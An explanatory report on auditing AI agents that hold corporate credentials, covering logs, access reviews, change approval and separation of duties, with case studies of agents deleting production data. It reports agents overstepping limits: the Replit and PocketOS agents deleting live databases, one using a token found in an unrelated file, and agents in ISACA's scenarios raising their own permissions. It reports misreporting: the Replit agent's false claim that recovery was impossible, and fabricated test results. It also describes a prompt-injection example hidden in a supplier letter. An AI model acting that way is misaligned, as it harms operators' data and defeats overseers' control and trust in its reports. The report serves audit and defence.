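# Auditing AI agents that act as users and hold privileged credentials on corporate networks

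## AI agents with credentials, and what an audit is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to the person who typed the question, an agent can send an email, change a row in a database or restart a server. Inside a company, most of those actions require a login, so companies give their agents accounts and credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let the holder into a system. Auditing an agent means checking, usually after the fact, whether it did only what its operator (the organisation or team that runs it) permits and claims. Auditors have long checked people and ordinary business software this way, and much of that experience applies to agents. Where it doesn't, the reasons are mostly how an agent works and who keeps the records of its work.

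Many large companies have moved past trials of AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran between 4 May and 8 June. Of the respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22 percent. Respondents most often named IT, knowledge management and software engineering. IT credentials tend to give broad access, but the survey did not measure how much access the agents had.

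A poll by the trade publication VentureBeat comes closer to that. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56 percent of the August respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either let some changes go into production (the live systems that staff and customers use) with only automated checks, or were preparing to do so within a year. The July figure was 75 percent. Some of the fall may be due to differences in who answered each month, and the figures combine current practice with plans. Even at the lower figure, making changes to live systems without human review is a common goal.

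### One run, step by step

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet technical standards, describes an agent's work as a loop. A user or another program sends a request. The agent passes it to the language model along with other context, such as standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model's output selects a tool, the agent runs it, and the result goes back to the model as further context. The cycle repeats until the task ends.

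At each of these steps, the "agent" in the draft is a program around the model. Engineers call this program the harness. An auditor has to distinguish the harness from the model, because the harness executes the tool calls and usually writes the log.

Suppose a clerk in accounts payable asks an agent to work through the morning's letters from suppliers, and one supplier writes that it has changed banks. The harness sends the clerk's request and the text of the letter to the model. The model proposes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool that updates supplier records, the supplier's number and the new bank account number. Nothing has changed yet, because a language model produces only text. The harness reads that text and executes the call with a credential, since the payment system accepts changes only from accounts it recognises. The payment system checks the credential, overwrites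 the old account number and returns a confirmation. The harness then adds an entry to the agent log and sends the confirmation to the model, which proposes the next call or closes the task.

Where the credential is kept depends on the product. In a simple set-up, the harness keeps it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes two other arrangements that the company, which makes the Claude models, has used in turn. In the older one, a single container (a closed-off environment in which software runs) held the harness, the log, the model-generated code and the credentials. In the newer one, the tokens for outside tools sit in a vault. A proxy between the agent and the tool fetches the token and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness handles it. The choice affects the records as well as the risk of theft, because anyone who can read a credential can use it outside the loop,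 and a harness doesn't log calls it did not make.

The change of bank details can leave traces in four places.

| Record | Who writes it | What it holds in the example | Can the agent or its harness alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The harness | The clerk's request, the proposed call, the result | Often yes; in any case the harness decides what goes in |
| Grant log | The authorization server, the system that decides and records who may access what | The permission (grant) that covered the call, if the company uses such a server | No, if another team runs the server and the agent's credential gives no access to it |
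| Change history | The payment system | The old and new account numbers, the time, the account that made the change | No, unless the credential also allows edits to the history |
| Stored model traffic | The model's provider, where it keeps a copy | The text that went to the model and came back | No, unless the operator hosts the model itself |

Every row except the agent log can serve as an independent record, meaning one that another system writes about the same actions and that the agent and its harness cannot alter. This independence is a matter of degree. The authorization server and the payment system usually belong to the same company as the agent, so the operator may be able to alter their logs even if the harness cannot.

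Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the log in the newer design as append-only, meaning that entries can be added but not changed or removed, and as covering every model call, tool call and result. The log is stored outside the harness and survives if the harness crashes. However, the harness still supplies the entries during the loop, so an auditor who reads them is reading the harness's own account of what happened.

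The name in the payment system's history also depends on which identity the agent logs in with. If the agent uses the clerk's identity (impersonation), the history shows only the clerk. If it acts for the clerk under its own identity (delegation), the history can show both. Kasselman and colleagues require audit trails to record the user for whom an agent acts.

### Why an agent is not a service account

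For decades, companies have run software under service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. A script that copies a database every night might have one. ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, describes such accounts as relatively predictable, with fixed permissions and known functions. An auditor can read the script to learn what the account will do.

With an agent there is no such script to read. *Assembly Required*, published by IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, says that an agent decides while it runs which tools to call and in what order. It also agrees with Kasselman and colleagues that an agent is a workload like any other running software, which needs an identifier, credentials and authorization. These points are compatible because existing standards can establish which agent has logged in but not what it will do next.

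A backup script whose account has the right to delete the database will not delete it if the script contains no such command. The excess permission is a weakness that an attacker might exploit or a careless programmer might trigger by mistake. With an agent, the model might select any action the credential allows at any time, perhaps for a reason that looked sound in context. According to ISACA, agents can generate and deploy code, create new identities and make access decisions in real time.

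Other people's text can also steer an agent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably treat the material as data only. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in a web page, file or email that they expect an agent to read and follow. In the accounts payable example, the supplier's letter might contain an instruction in small print to redirect payments for three other suppliers too. If the model follows it, the attacker does not need to steal a password or break into anything, because the harness executes the calls with a valid credential and the payment system detects nothing wrong.

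An injected instruction can also lead to the theft of credentials. Anthropic says that in its older design, the instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment, where the tokens were stored. An attacker with those tokens could start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens an obvious remedy, but it did not want to rely on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could do with a limited token, so it moved the tokens out of the agent's environment. It says on another page that credentials that never enter that environment cannot leak from it. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the reasoning holds for theft. The change does not prevent the attack in the letter with the small print, because there the agent never needs to see the token. It only needs the proxy to make a call that the token permits.

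ISACA argues that auditors must now establish why an action occurred as well as who did what. The measures it recommends include logging the agent's inputs, decision pathways and rejected alternatives. The inputs are certainly worth logging, since they would include any injected instruction. The model's stated reason for its own action deserves more caution, because it is also text produced by the system being audited.

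### Claims, controls and evidence

An audit checks a claim against stated criteria, using evidence. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes this structure from the international standard for assurance engagements. Under that standard, a practitioner asks before accepting the work whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this check, but an auditor can test the claim that no supplier's bank details changed in March without a second person's approval.

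A claim like that depends on a control, which is a procedure or technical measure that should prevent or detect an error or abuse. Here the control might be a setting in the payment system that holds every change of bank details until a second employee confirms it. The auditor tests the control, for instance by drawing a sample of March's changes and checking whether each was confirmed.

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine and report to its management and board. External auditors come from an outside firm and give an opinion that shareholders, regulators or customers may rely on. This difference affects which records each can accept. A log kept by another department may satisfy an internal auditor who is checking whether one team's agent acted properly. It may not satisfy an external auditor, who has to consider that the whole company might want a particular finding.

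*AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts management. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from internal sources only, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Collecting more poor evidence does not make up for its low quality. Asking company staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control works.

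The PCAOB standard concerns financial reporting and does not mention agents, but its categories fit them fairly well. An agent's log is information produced by the company, so the auditor must test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls meant to ensure them. Asking an agent to explain what it did is similar to interviewing staff, and the answers are limited as evidence in the same way.

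Separation of duties is the principle that no single user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. In its glossary entry *SoD*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Software can enforce the principle through the two-person rule, under which any authorised user may begin an operation but a different one must complete it. The software does this by comparing accounts, which works among employees because two accounts normally mean two people, either of whom can refuse. If one agent can use both accounts, or if the approver has delegated approvals to an agent that reads the same input, the payment still passes the account check but receives no independent second judgement.

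### Integrity and completeness

An auditor can trust a log only if it has both integrity and completeness, which are easy to confuse. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, and completeness means that every relevant action has an entry.

Hashes and digital signatures protect integrity. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or message, and it changes if the content changes. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a secret key, which only the key's holder can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. A log can use both. In a hash chain, for example, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone later edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

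Hashes and signatures cannot reveal errors or omissions made when the log was written. If the agent changed the bank details of three suppliers and the harness logged only two of the changes, the hashes and signatures on those two entries would still verify. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about false entries. A harness's seal on its own record shows only that the record has not changed since it was sealed, and the record may have been wrong from the start.

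Financial auditors check for both faults by testing occurrence (did the recorded transactions happen?) and completeness (are all the transactions recorded?). The two tests run in opposite directions. For the three suppliers, an auditor would look for each agent log entry in the payment system's history to find invented entries, then look for each change from that history in the agent log to find the missing one. Zhao asks for this two-way reconciliation whenever an operator claims to log every external action. It requires a second record from a different writer, because the agent log alone can't reveal an action it omits. It also covers only what the second writer could observe. The payment system's history doesn't show an email the agent sent, and an action that bypassed every recording component appears in none of their records.

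In each of the cases below, an auditor therefore needs to ask whose identity the agent used, what its credentials allowed, and who wrote the record.

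## Access reviews and change approvals applied to agents

Ordinary IT audits already test whether account holders still need their access, whether someone with authority approved each change to a live system, whether one person can carry a transaction through alone, and whether anyone reads the logs. Some of these tests work on the accounts payable agent just as they do on a clerk. The agent can pass others without giving the auditor much assurance.

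### Where the controls come from

Listed companies in the United States run many of these controls because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting and, at larger companies, an outside auditor to report on it too. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets the rules for that audit. Since company accounts sit in software, auditors also test IT general controls, which protect whole systems by governing who can access a program, who can change it and how staff run it. The IT risks in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* include staff with more access than their duties require and unauthorised changes to master files. The supplier bank details that the agent can change are master-file data.

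For a SOC 2 report, a cloud provider or other service company hires an accountant to examine its controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, then shows customers the result. The criteria overlap with other frameworks. For example, OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*, a third-party mapping, links that control to three SOC 2 criteria (CC5.1, CC6.6 and PI1.2).

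The control's number comes from NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Four of the controls in that catalogue matter most for agents' access reviews and change approvals.

| Control | Requirement in NIST's words | Question for the accounts payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify and document "duties of individuals requiring separation" | Can the agent both enter and approve new bank details? |
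| AC-6, least privilege | Allow "only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" that their tasks need | Which records and functions can its credential reach? |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools "from unauthorized access, modification, and deletion" | Can the harness alter or delete its own log? |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" took an action | Does the payment history identify the agent as well as the clerk? |

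AC-6 and AU-10 expressly cover software that acts for a person, so an operator can't argue that the catalogue exempts agents, even while NIST is still drafting its AI overlays.

### Access review

In an access review, often held once a quarter, a system's owner receives a list of accounts and their permissions and confirms or removes each one. NIST leaves the frequency to the organisation. The purpose is to "validate the need for such privileges".

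In a hypothetical scenario from ISACA, a software team uses an agent to add capacity when traffic rises. The agent starts hundreds of containers, each with its own identity and a connection to internal systems. None has an owner or a formal review, and all of them disappear before the company's identity tools can act. An account that exists for thirty minutes in a 90-day quarter has roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of appearing in a list pulled at one random moment. A quarterly access review based on that list would report no problems without having covered the accounts the agent used.

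Other systems also use short-lived accounts, and NIST provides for them. Its optional additions to the basic account control include creating and removing accounts automatically under rules set in advance, and automatically auditing every creation, change and removal. An auditor can then review the rule instead of the accounts, checking who approved it, what access it gives, and whether the creation records match it. This works as long as the rule fixes the permissions. If the agent may choose them for each new identity, the auditor must again judge hundreds of separate decisions.

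A permanent agent account will appear on the review list, but it is harder to review than an employee's account. A manager can tell roughly what access a clerk needs from the clerk's job title. An agent may need write access to supplier records when a letter arrives with a supplier's new bank details, but only read access for the rest of the day. A quarterly reviewer can ask only whether the agent ever needs write access, and so approves all the access that any of its tasks might require.

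NIST wants organizations to tell account managers when a user leaves or changes jobs, and a personnel department can supply that notice. But account managers get no such notice when a team gives its agent a new model, longer instructions or another tool, although each of these can change what the agent does with the same permissions.

The list also shows only access that someone granted. A post that the company QA sponsored on ISACA's blog describes a test in which evaluators denied an agent the credentials for its task and the agent extracted them from system memory. The post does not identify the test, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the weakness resembles the one in Anthropic's older design, where the agent could reach the tokens. An access review of such a system would have to include every credential in the agent's environment to be useful.

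AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 6* (2021), part of an Australian auditing standard, gives an example of a general IT control: users log in with their own credentials and not another user's. An agent that logs in as a clerk fails this control by logging in, whatever it does afterward, unless the operator can argue that the agent is merely the clerk's tool, like a web browser. That is difficult to argue if the agent works while the clerk is asleep.

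### Change approval

A change ticket records what someone wants to change in a live system, who approved it and when it took effect. Auditors take a list of actual changes and look for each one's ticket.

In another of ISACA's hypothetical scenarios, an agent is assigned to improve a system's performance. It rewrites a configuration script and, using logic from earlier successful attempts, raises its own permissions to get a higher limit on its requests to another system. Auditors later ask why a service account had elevated access for thirty minutes. They find no ticket, only the log line "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task." ISACA says the AI system itself approved the elevation.

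A more accurate answer is that nobody approved the change. The PCAOB's definition of internal control refers to "authorizations of management and directors", which an agent cannot supply. The traditional audit test works here because the missing ticket exposes the change, although ISACA presents its scenarios as cases that break traditional audit models. The underlying fault, an account that can raise its own permissions, is also old. NIST's optional rules for mandatory access control would prevent it, because they bar the holder of an access right from passing it on or changing the rules that govern access.

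Volume is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the agent takes 200,000 actions a quarter, or about 2,200 a day. At one minute each, approving them all would take about 37 hours of human work a day. Operators therefore have to approve whole classes of routine actions in advance and reserve individual approval for the few actions that could do serious damage. The auditor then has to check whether each class has an enforced limit. Permission to correct spelling mistakes in supplier addresses, for example, is adequately limited only if the payment system prevents the agent from editing any other field. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent may exceed it.

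Changes to the agent itself need tickets too. COSO, which five accounting and auditing associations sponsor, publishes a widely used framework for internal control, and in February 2026 it released guidance on applying the framework to generative AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) calls for treating prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources as rigorously as any other controlled configuration. According to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*, COSO also wants companies to test changes to an agent's routing before deploying them, and to document the expected route so that staff can detect deviations.

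Change control for agents is mostly ordinary change control applied to more items. Models hosted by an outside provider are the exception. As Emett points out, a vendor's update can shift a system's performance, and customers have limited visibility into what the vendor changes and how often. The operator may therefore have no ticket for the most important change to an agent.

### Separation of duties

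In ISACA's remaining scenario, also hypothetical, an agent manages a company's knowledge system. It analyses the tasks of a new AI assistant and grants the assistant read access without anyone's approval. When someone asks why, the agent replies, "Access was necessary to complete the user's requested objective." ISACA considers this a violation of separation of duties, even though the agent's decision was technically sound by its own account.

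Auditors can look for separation-of-duties violations in the usual way, by searching for accounts that hold two incompatible permissions, such as judging a request for access and granting it. With agents, the search has to go beyond single accounts, because one harness may hold several credentials and an agent may gain further access by instructing other agents. NIST already advises organisations to consider their systems as a whole, because violations can span several of them.

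Separation of duties is less certain to work among agents. According to NIST, it "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". But two agents that run on the same model can fail together without colluding, because the same small print in a supplier's letter can mislead both. NIST also suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder, but replacing one copy of a model with another adds no protection.

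Emett proposes cross-checking outputs across independent models. That should catch some errors, but the models read the same supplier's letter, and an attacker can write it to mislead all of them. Unless the operator can show that its models rarely fail on the same input, an auditor has good reason to accept only a person or a fixed rule as the second check.

The auditor also has to assess whoever performs the approval. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor must determine whether "the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". An employee's job description, training and experience can help show this. *ISA 330*, an international auditing standard, uses the wording "by whom or by what means", which is broad enough to include an agent. The auditor would still need other evidence of the agent's competence, such as its error rate on realistic test cases.

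### Log review

NIST asks organisations to review their logs for inappropriate or unusual activity. For a person, unusual activity can be a login in the middle of the night or from an unfamiliar place. An agent may work all night from a data centre, so the reviewer needs a baseline of which tools it normally uses, on which records and how often.

A tool's name reveals little about whether a call is legitimate. An agent calls the same tool to update a supplier record whether the new bank account belongs to the supplier or to a thief. Another of NIST's optional additions addresses this for privileged commands by having reviewers analyse the full text of each command, including its parameters, on a separate system.

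AU-9 needs hardly any adaptation for agents. NIST explains that people with privileged access who are themselves under audit may obstruct the audit or modify its records, and it recommends separating log management from other privileges. The same reasoning applies to a harness that can edit its own log, so an auditor who finds one can report it on those existing grounds.

AU-10 is harder to satisfy. If the agent acts under the clerk's identity, the clerk can deny having changed the bank details, and the payment system's history cannot show whether the clerk or the agent did it. The agent log might show this, but the harness wrote that log.

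### How many actions an auditor has to check

Auditors test manual controls differently from automated ones. People take shortcuts and make mistakes. The consistency of a manual control "cannot therefore be assumed", according to an older text of the international standard on risk assessment on the Chartered Accountants Ireland site. Auditors check a sample of occasions to see whether staff applied the control each time.

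Software, by contrast, can apply the same predefined rule to large volumes of transactions, which AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021) lists among the benefits of IT. The PCAOB lets auditors take advantage of this through benchmarking. An auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline, and may rely on it in later years without repeating the test if the control has not changed and the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The PCAOB does not specify how often to set a new baseline, but Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, says three years is generally considered appropriate.

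An agent's behavior varies too much to be tested only once. Emett describes generative AI as "probabilistic, not deterministic" and recommends treating its outputs as claims that need validation. Even without that randomness, the agent's behavior would still depend on its inputs. The PCAOB notes that an automated control may depend on related data, such as the rate table used in an interest calculation. For the accounts payable agent, the related data include every letter a supplier sends. Confirming that the program is unchanged is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do next.

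An agent also acts so often that a small sample can miss hundreds of unauthorised actions. Suppose 0.1 percent of its 200,000 actions in a quarter, or 200, are unauthorised, and the auditor checks 25 actions at random. Each sampled action has a 99.9 percent chance of being authorised, so the chance that all 25 are is 0.999^25, or about 97.5 percent. The auditor therefore has only about a 2.5 percent chance of finding even one of the 200.

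A clean sample of 25 supports only a weak conclusion. If the rate of unauthorised actions is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^25, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 11 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 11 percent, so there could still be more than 22,000 unauthorised actions.

If 0.1 percent of items are faulty, the auditor needs to sample about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, since the sample size n must satisfy 0.999^n ≤ 0.05. At five minutes per item, the review would take 250 hours for one agent and one quarter.

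The same error rate has smaller consequences when a person makes the changes. At one in a thousand, a clerk who makes 2,000 changes a quarter makes two unauthorised ones. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, and that rate might well be acceptable. For the agent, it means 200 unauthorised actions, any of which could be a fraudulent payment.

These figures hold only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list. AuditBoard, which sells audit software, reports that auditors now have to prove completeness, and that this is especially hard for IT general controls such as change management. If the list comes from the agent log and the harness left out the 200 unauthorised actions, neither a sample of 25 nor one of 3,000 will find any of them. For changes to bank details, the auditor should draw the sample from the payment system's history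 instead.

### Continuous auditing

One reply is that companies can use their existing controls for agents instead of creating new ones, as long as they apply them continuously and to every identity. Much of the professional guidance supports this view. Emett adapts COSO's existing framework instead of creating a separate one, treats traditional IT general controls as still necessary, and wants risk assessment, change control and monitoring to be continuous or moving in that direction. Lamb (2026) called the result a practical roadmap in *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*, published in the magazine of the Institute of Internal Auditors, one of COSO's sponsors. ISACA recommends registering agents through the same documented process as other accounts.

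The PCAOB has taken less visible action. Its Investor Advisory Group heard a presentation on AI in April 2026 (Center for Audit Quality, 2026), but the PCAOB's standard still describes whoever performs a control as a person.

Much of the reply is correct. Checking all 200,000 actions removes the sampling problem, and a computer can do it easily when a fixed rule defines what the operator permits. For example, if every change of bank details needs a second employee's approval, a query that compares the payment system's changes with its approvals will find each exception in that system.

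The setting that holds a change until someone approves it is ordinary software. The auditor can test it under the PCAOB's benchmarking rules and keep relying on it even if the agent behaves erratically, as long as the agent cannot change the setting or use an approver's account. Testing the fixed limits around an agent is therefore more useful than testing the agent itself.

Other questions, such as whether the agent needed to open a particular contract or whether an email disclosed too much, require judgement rather than a fixed rule, and an automated monitor will sometimes get them wrong. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the 200 unauthorised actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will produce about 2,180 alerts a quarter, of which 180 are real, so staff will have to clear eleven false alarms for each real one. The PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which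 the SEC has published, include considerations for investigating the items that an auditor's tests identify. Such investigations would probably account for much of the cost of continuous auditing. If the monitor is a language model, someone also has to test its error rates.

Kale (2026) writes in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* that organisations with agents probably already have some controls, such as human approval of high-impact actions or activity logs, and that many also base access on roles. Controls that rely on a fixed property of a system carry over to agents unchanged: separate logins, a ban on accounts raising their own permissions, protected logs, and a payment system that requires a second person. Change control needs only a wider scope. Periodic access review needs an addition for short-lived identities and a better account of what each task requires. Individual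 approval of every action, separation of duties between similar agents, and small samples of an agent's behaviour do not carry over, because they rely on human speed or independence.

The QA post on ISACA's blog goes further than continuous checking, arguing that an agent can do irreversible harm within seconds, so "the only audit that matters is the one that can stop the action". But a mechanism that blocks an action is a control, not an audit, and auditors who ran it would be testing their own work. The PCAOB separates the two by excluding the auditor's procedures from a company's internal control, so management would have to run the blocking mechanism and auditors would test it. The post's point about speed still holds, since a quarterly review that finds an excessive permission comes too late if the agent has already used it.

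## Production data deleted by agents with broad permissions

Coding agents deleted live databases at two companies, in July 2025 and April 2026, using access that the systems accepted as valid. Both companies eventually got their data back. A third incident, at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025, did less damage. Amazon and some of its employees disagree about whether the agent or its permissions caused it.

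### Replit and the SaaStr database

Replit runs a platform where users describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes the code. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it on X as he went. Tom's Hardware reported that on day 9 he found the agent had deleted a live database. That was 18 July, counting from TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, which dates his fourth day to 13 July. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

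Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit and used Replit's own database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit later wrote, in an announcement carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that its apps at the time used "a single database for both development and live customer data". The access that let the agent build and test the app therefore also reached the live records, and the agent did not have to find or steal a password.

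The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune. In a conventional freeze, an administrator might switch off deployments or withdraw write access until the freeze ends. The agent must still have had write access during Lemkin's freeze, because the deletion went through. SaaStr later called for change controls that AI agents cannot bypass.

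After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that covers "any database changes". Vanlightly, a software engineer, recounts that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. Fast Company instead credits Replit with the recovery. SaaStr, in its first-hand account, also reports that the recovery succeeded despite the agent's claim.

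The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry also lists fabricated test results and fake data among the reported faults. The agent correctly admitted deleting the data but wrongly said it could not be recovered. Lemkin could not have told from the wording which statement was false, and he could check the claim about recovery only by reading the documentation or trying the rollback.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

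PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway's API a command to delete the volume, which held the production database.

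Crane puts the time at nine seconds. He does not say whether this includes the search for the token, but either way a person would have had almost no time to notice and intervene.

Railway had reason to dispute Crane's account, but it confirms the central facts. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the same command and agrees that the agent took a token stored on the user's machine. Crane, who had created the token to add and remove web domains, says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab disagrees. He says that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

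The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, tried creating Railway tokens and found that even the narrowest, a token for one project, could do anything within one environment. A token for changing domains in production could therefore also delete volumes there. Neither side's account fully describes this problem. Railway was right that narrower tokens existed, but the test suggests that none would have allowed only domain changes.

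PocketOS had no freeze in force and relied on written rules in the project's configuration, including one against guessing and, as the agent later quoted it, one against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of source code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose plainly did. A permission check on the token would not have depended on how the model read the rule.

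Crane contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He believed Railway's backups had been deleted with the volume because, according to its documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

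Railway also kept off-site backups for disaster recovery. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact. PocketOS had gone about two days without the data because neither the dashboard nor the documentation showed Crane that the off-site copy existed.

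### Why a confession is not a log

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing". The Daily WTF objected that a language model cannot go on the record, because its reply is a plausible continuation of the preceding text.

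The objection follows from how the model produces such a reply. If the session is still open, the harness sends the model Crane's question together with the earlier conversation, which may include the project rules, the command and its result. The model then produces text that fits this input. It can list the broken rules and describe the deletion because the rules and the command are in the input, but it does not look up a stored record of why it produced the command. In a new session, the model might have little to work from except Crane's description of the deletion.

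*Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, published by the software company ServiceNow, advises readers to demand session logs instead of generated explanations. The article promotes a ServiceNow product, but the advice doesn't depend on that product. The wording of a later question can change an agent's explanation but not a log entry. Lemkin asked Replit's agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A model could produce an admission from that question alone. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic to appease a user, which makes an agent's agreement with an angry user even less informative.

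The PocketOS confession can be compared with the other evidence.

| Point | The agent's explanation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | It deleted a volume through the API without a request from the user | Railway confirms the command and the deletion |
| The token | No mention in the text Crane published | Crane and Railway agree that the agent found it on the user's machine |
| The reason | It guessed that the deletion would affect staging only | Railway's record of the command cannot confirm or refute this |

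The confession's omission of the token matters most for an audit. An auditor who relied on the confession would report that the agent had failed to read the documentation, but would miss that it had used a credential issued for a different job. The stated reason may be correct. Session log text from before the command, in which the model assumed that the volume belonged to staging, would support it, though such reasoning text has its own limits. Without such evidence, the explanation is plausible but unverified.

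The Daily WTF goes further and says that a language model cannot explain its reasoning at all. An auditor needs only the weaker claim that a reader cannot tell from the text whether an explanation is true. The explanation may still point to a command or a file worth checking. An auditor could test it by putting the same question to several copies of the session and, in some of them, accusing the agent of things it did not do. If the agent confesses to those as well, its confession to the real deletion adds nothing to the evidence.

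Railway's own record also cannot establish that an agent deleted the volume, only that the token was used to delete it. According to Abdelwahab, the API treated the request as it would one from a person's command line or an automated script. The evidence that an agent did it comes from Crane's account and the session log from his own machine.

### The dispute over Kiro

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December and that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, including Amazon employees.

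Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reports that the engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. The Stack quotes a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

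Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

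Amazon argues that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. It has identified a real control failure, since a narrower role would have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent attempted it. But the agent may still have made a difference. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same error, in this case an agent did. To show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need evidence that engineers with the same role delete live environments about as often when they work by hand. Its public reply doesn't include that comparison.

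The employees' reading is also incomplete. If Kiro asked before deleting the environment and the engineer agreed, a person approved the deletion, however poorly. If it did not ask, either someone had changed the default or the safeguard failed. A log of Kiro's commands and authorisation requests would show which happened, but neither the newspaper's account nor Amazon's reply includes one. Until such a log is public, the most defensible reading is that the role made the deletion possible and the agent selected it, while the engineer's part remains unclear.

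Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second event. The Financial Times reported two outages and said Amazon had told it that the second did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event impacted AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event affected only an internal system outside AWS, but Amazon did not explain this in its reply.

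Amazon attributed the incident to a misconfigured role. Correcting the role would have been enough if that were the only fault, but Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which can catch a bad decision by someone whose permissions are correct. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. The review would add little if the peer could be another agent running on the same model.

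### What an audit could have found

The conditions that allowed these agents to delete live data were in place beforehand, and ordinary audit tests could have found them, although an auditor could not have predicted that any of the agents would delete data on a particular day.

| Incident | Condition before the incident | Test that could have found it | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Development and live data shared a database, and the freeze left the agent able to write to it | Ask the agent's account to add a harmless test record during a freeze | Replit separated the two databases |
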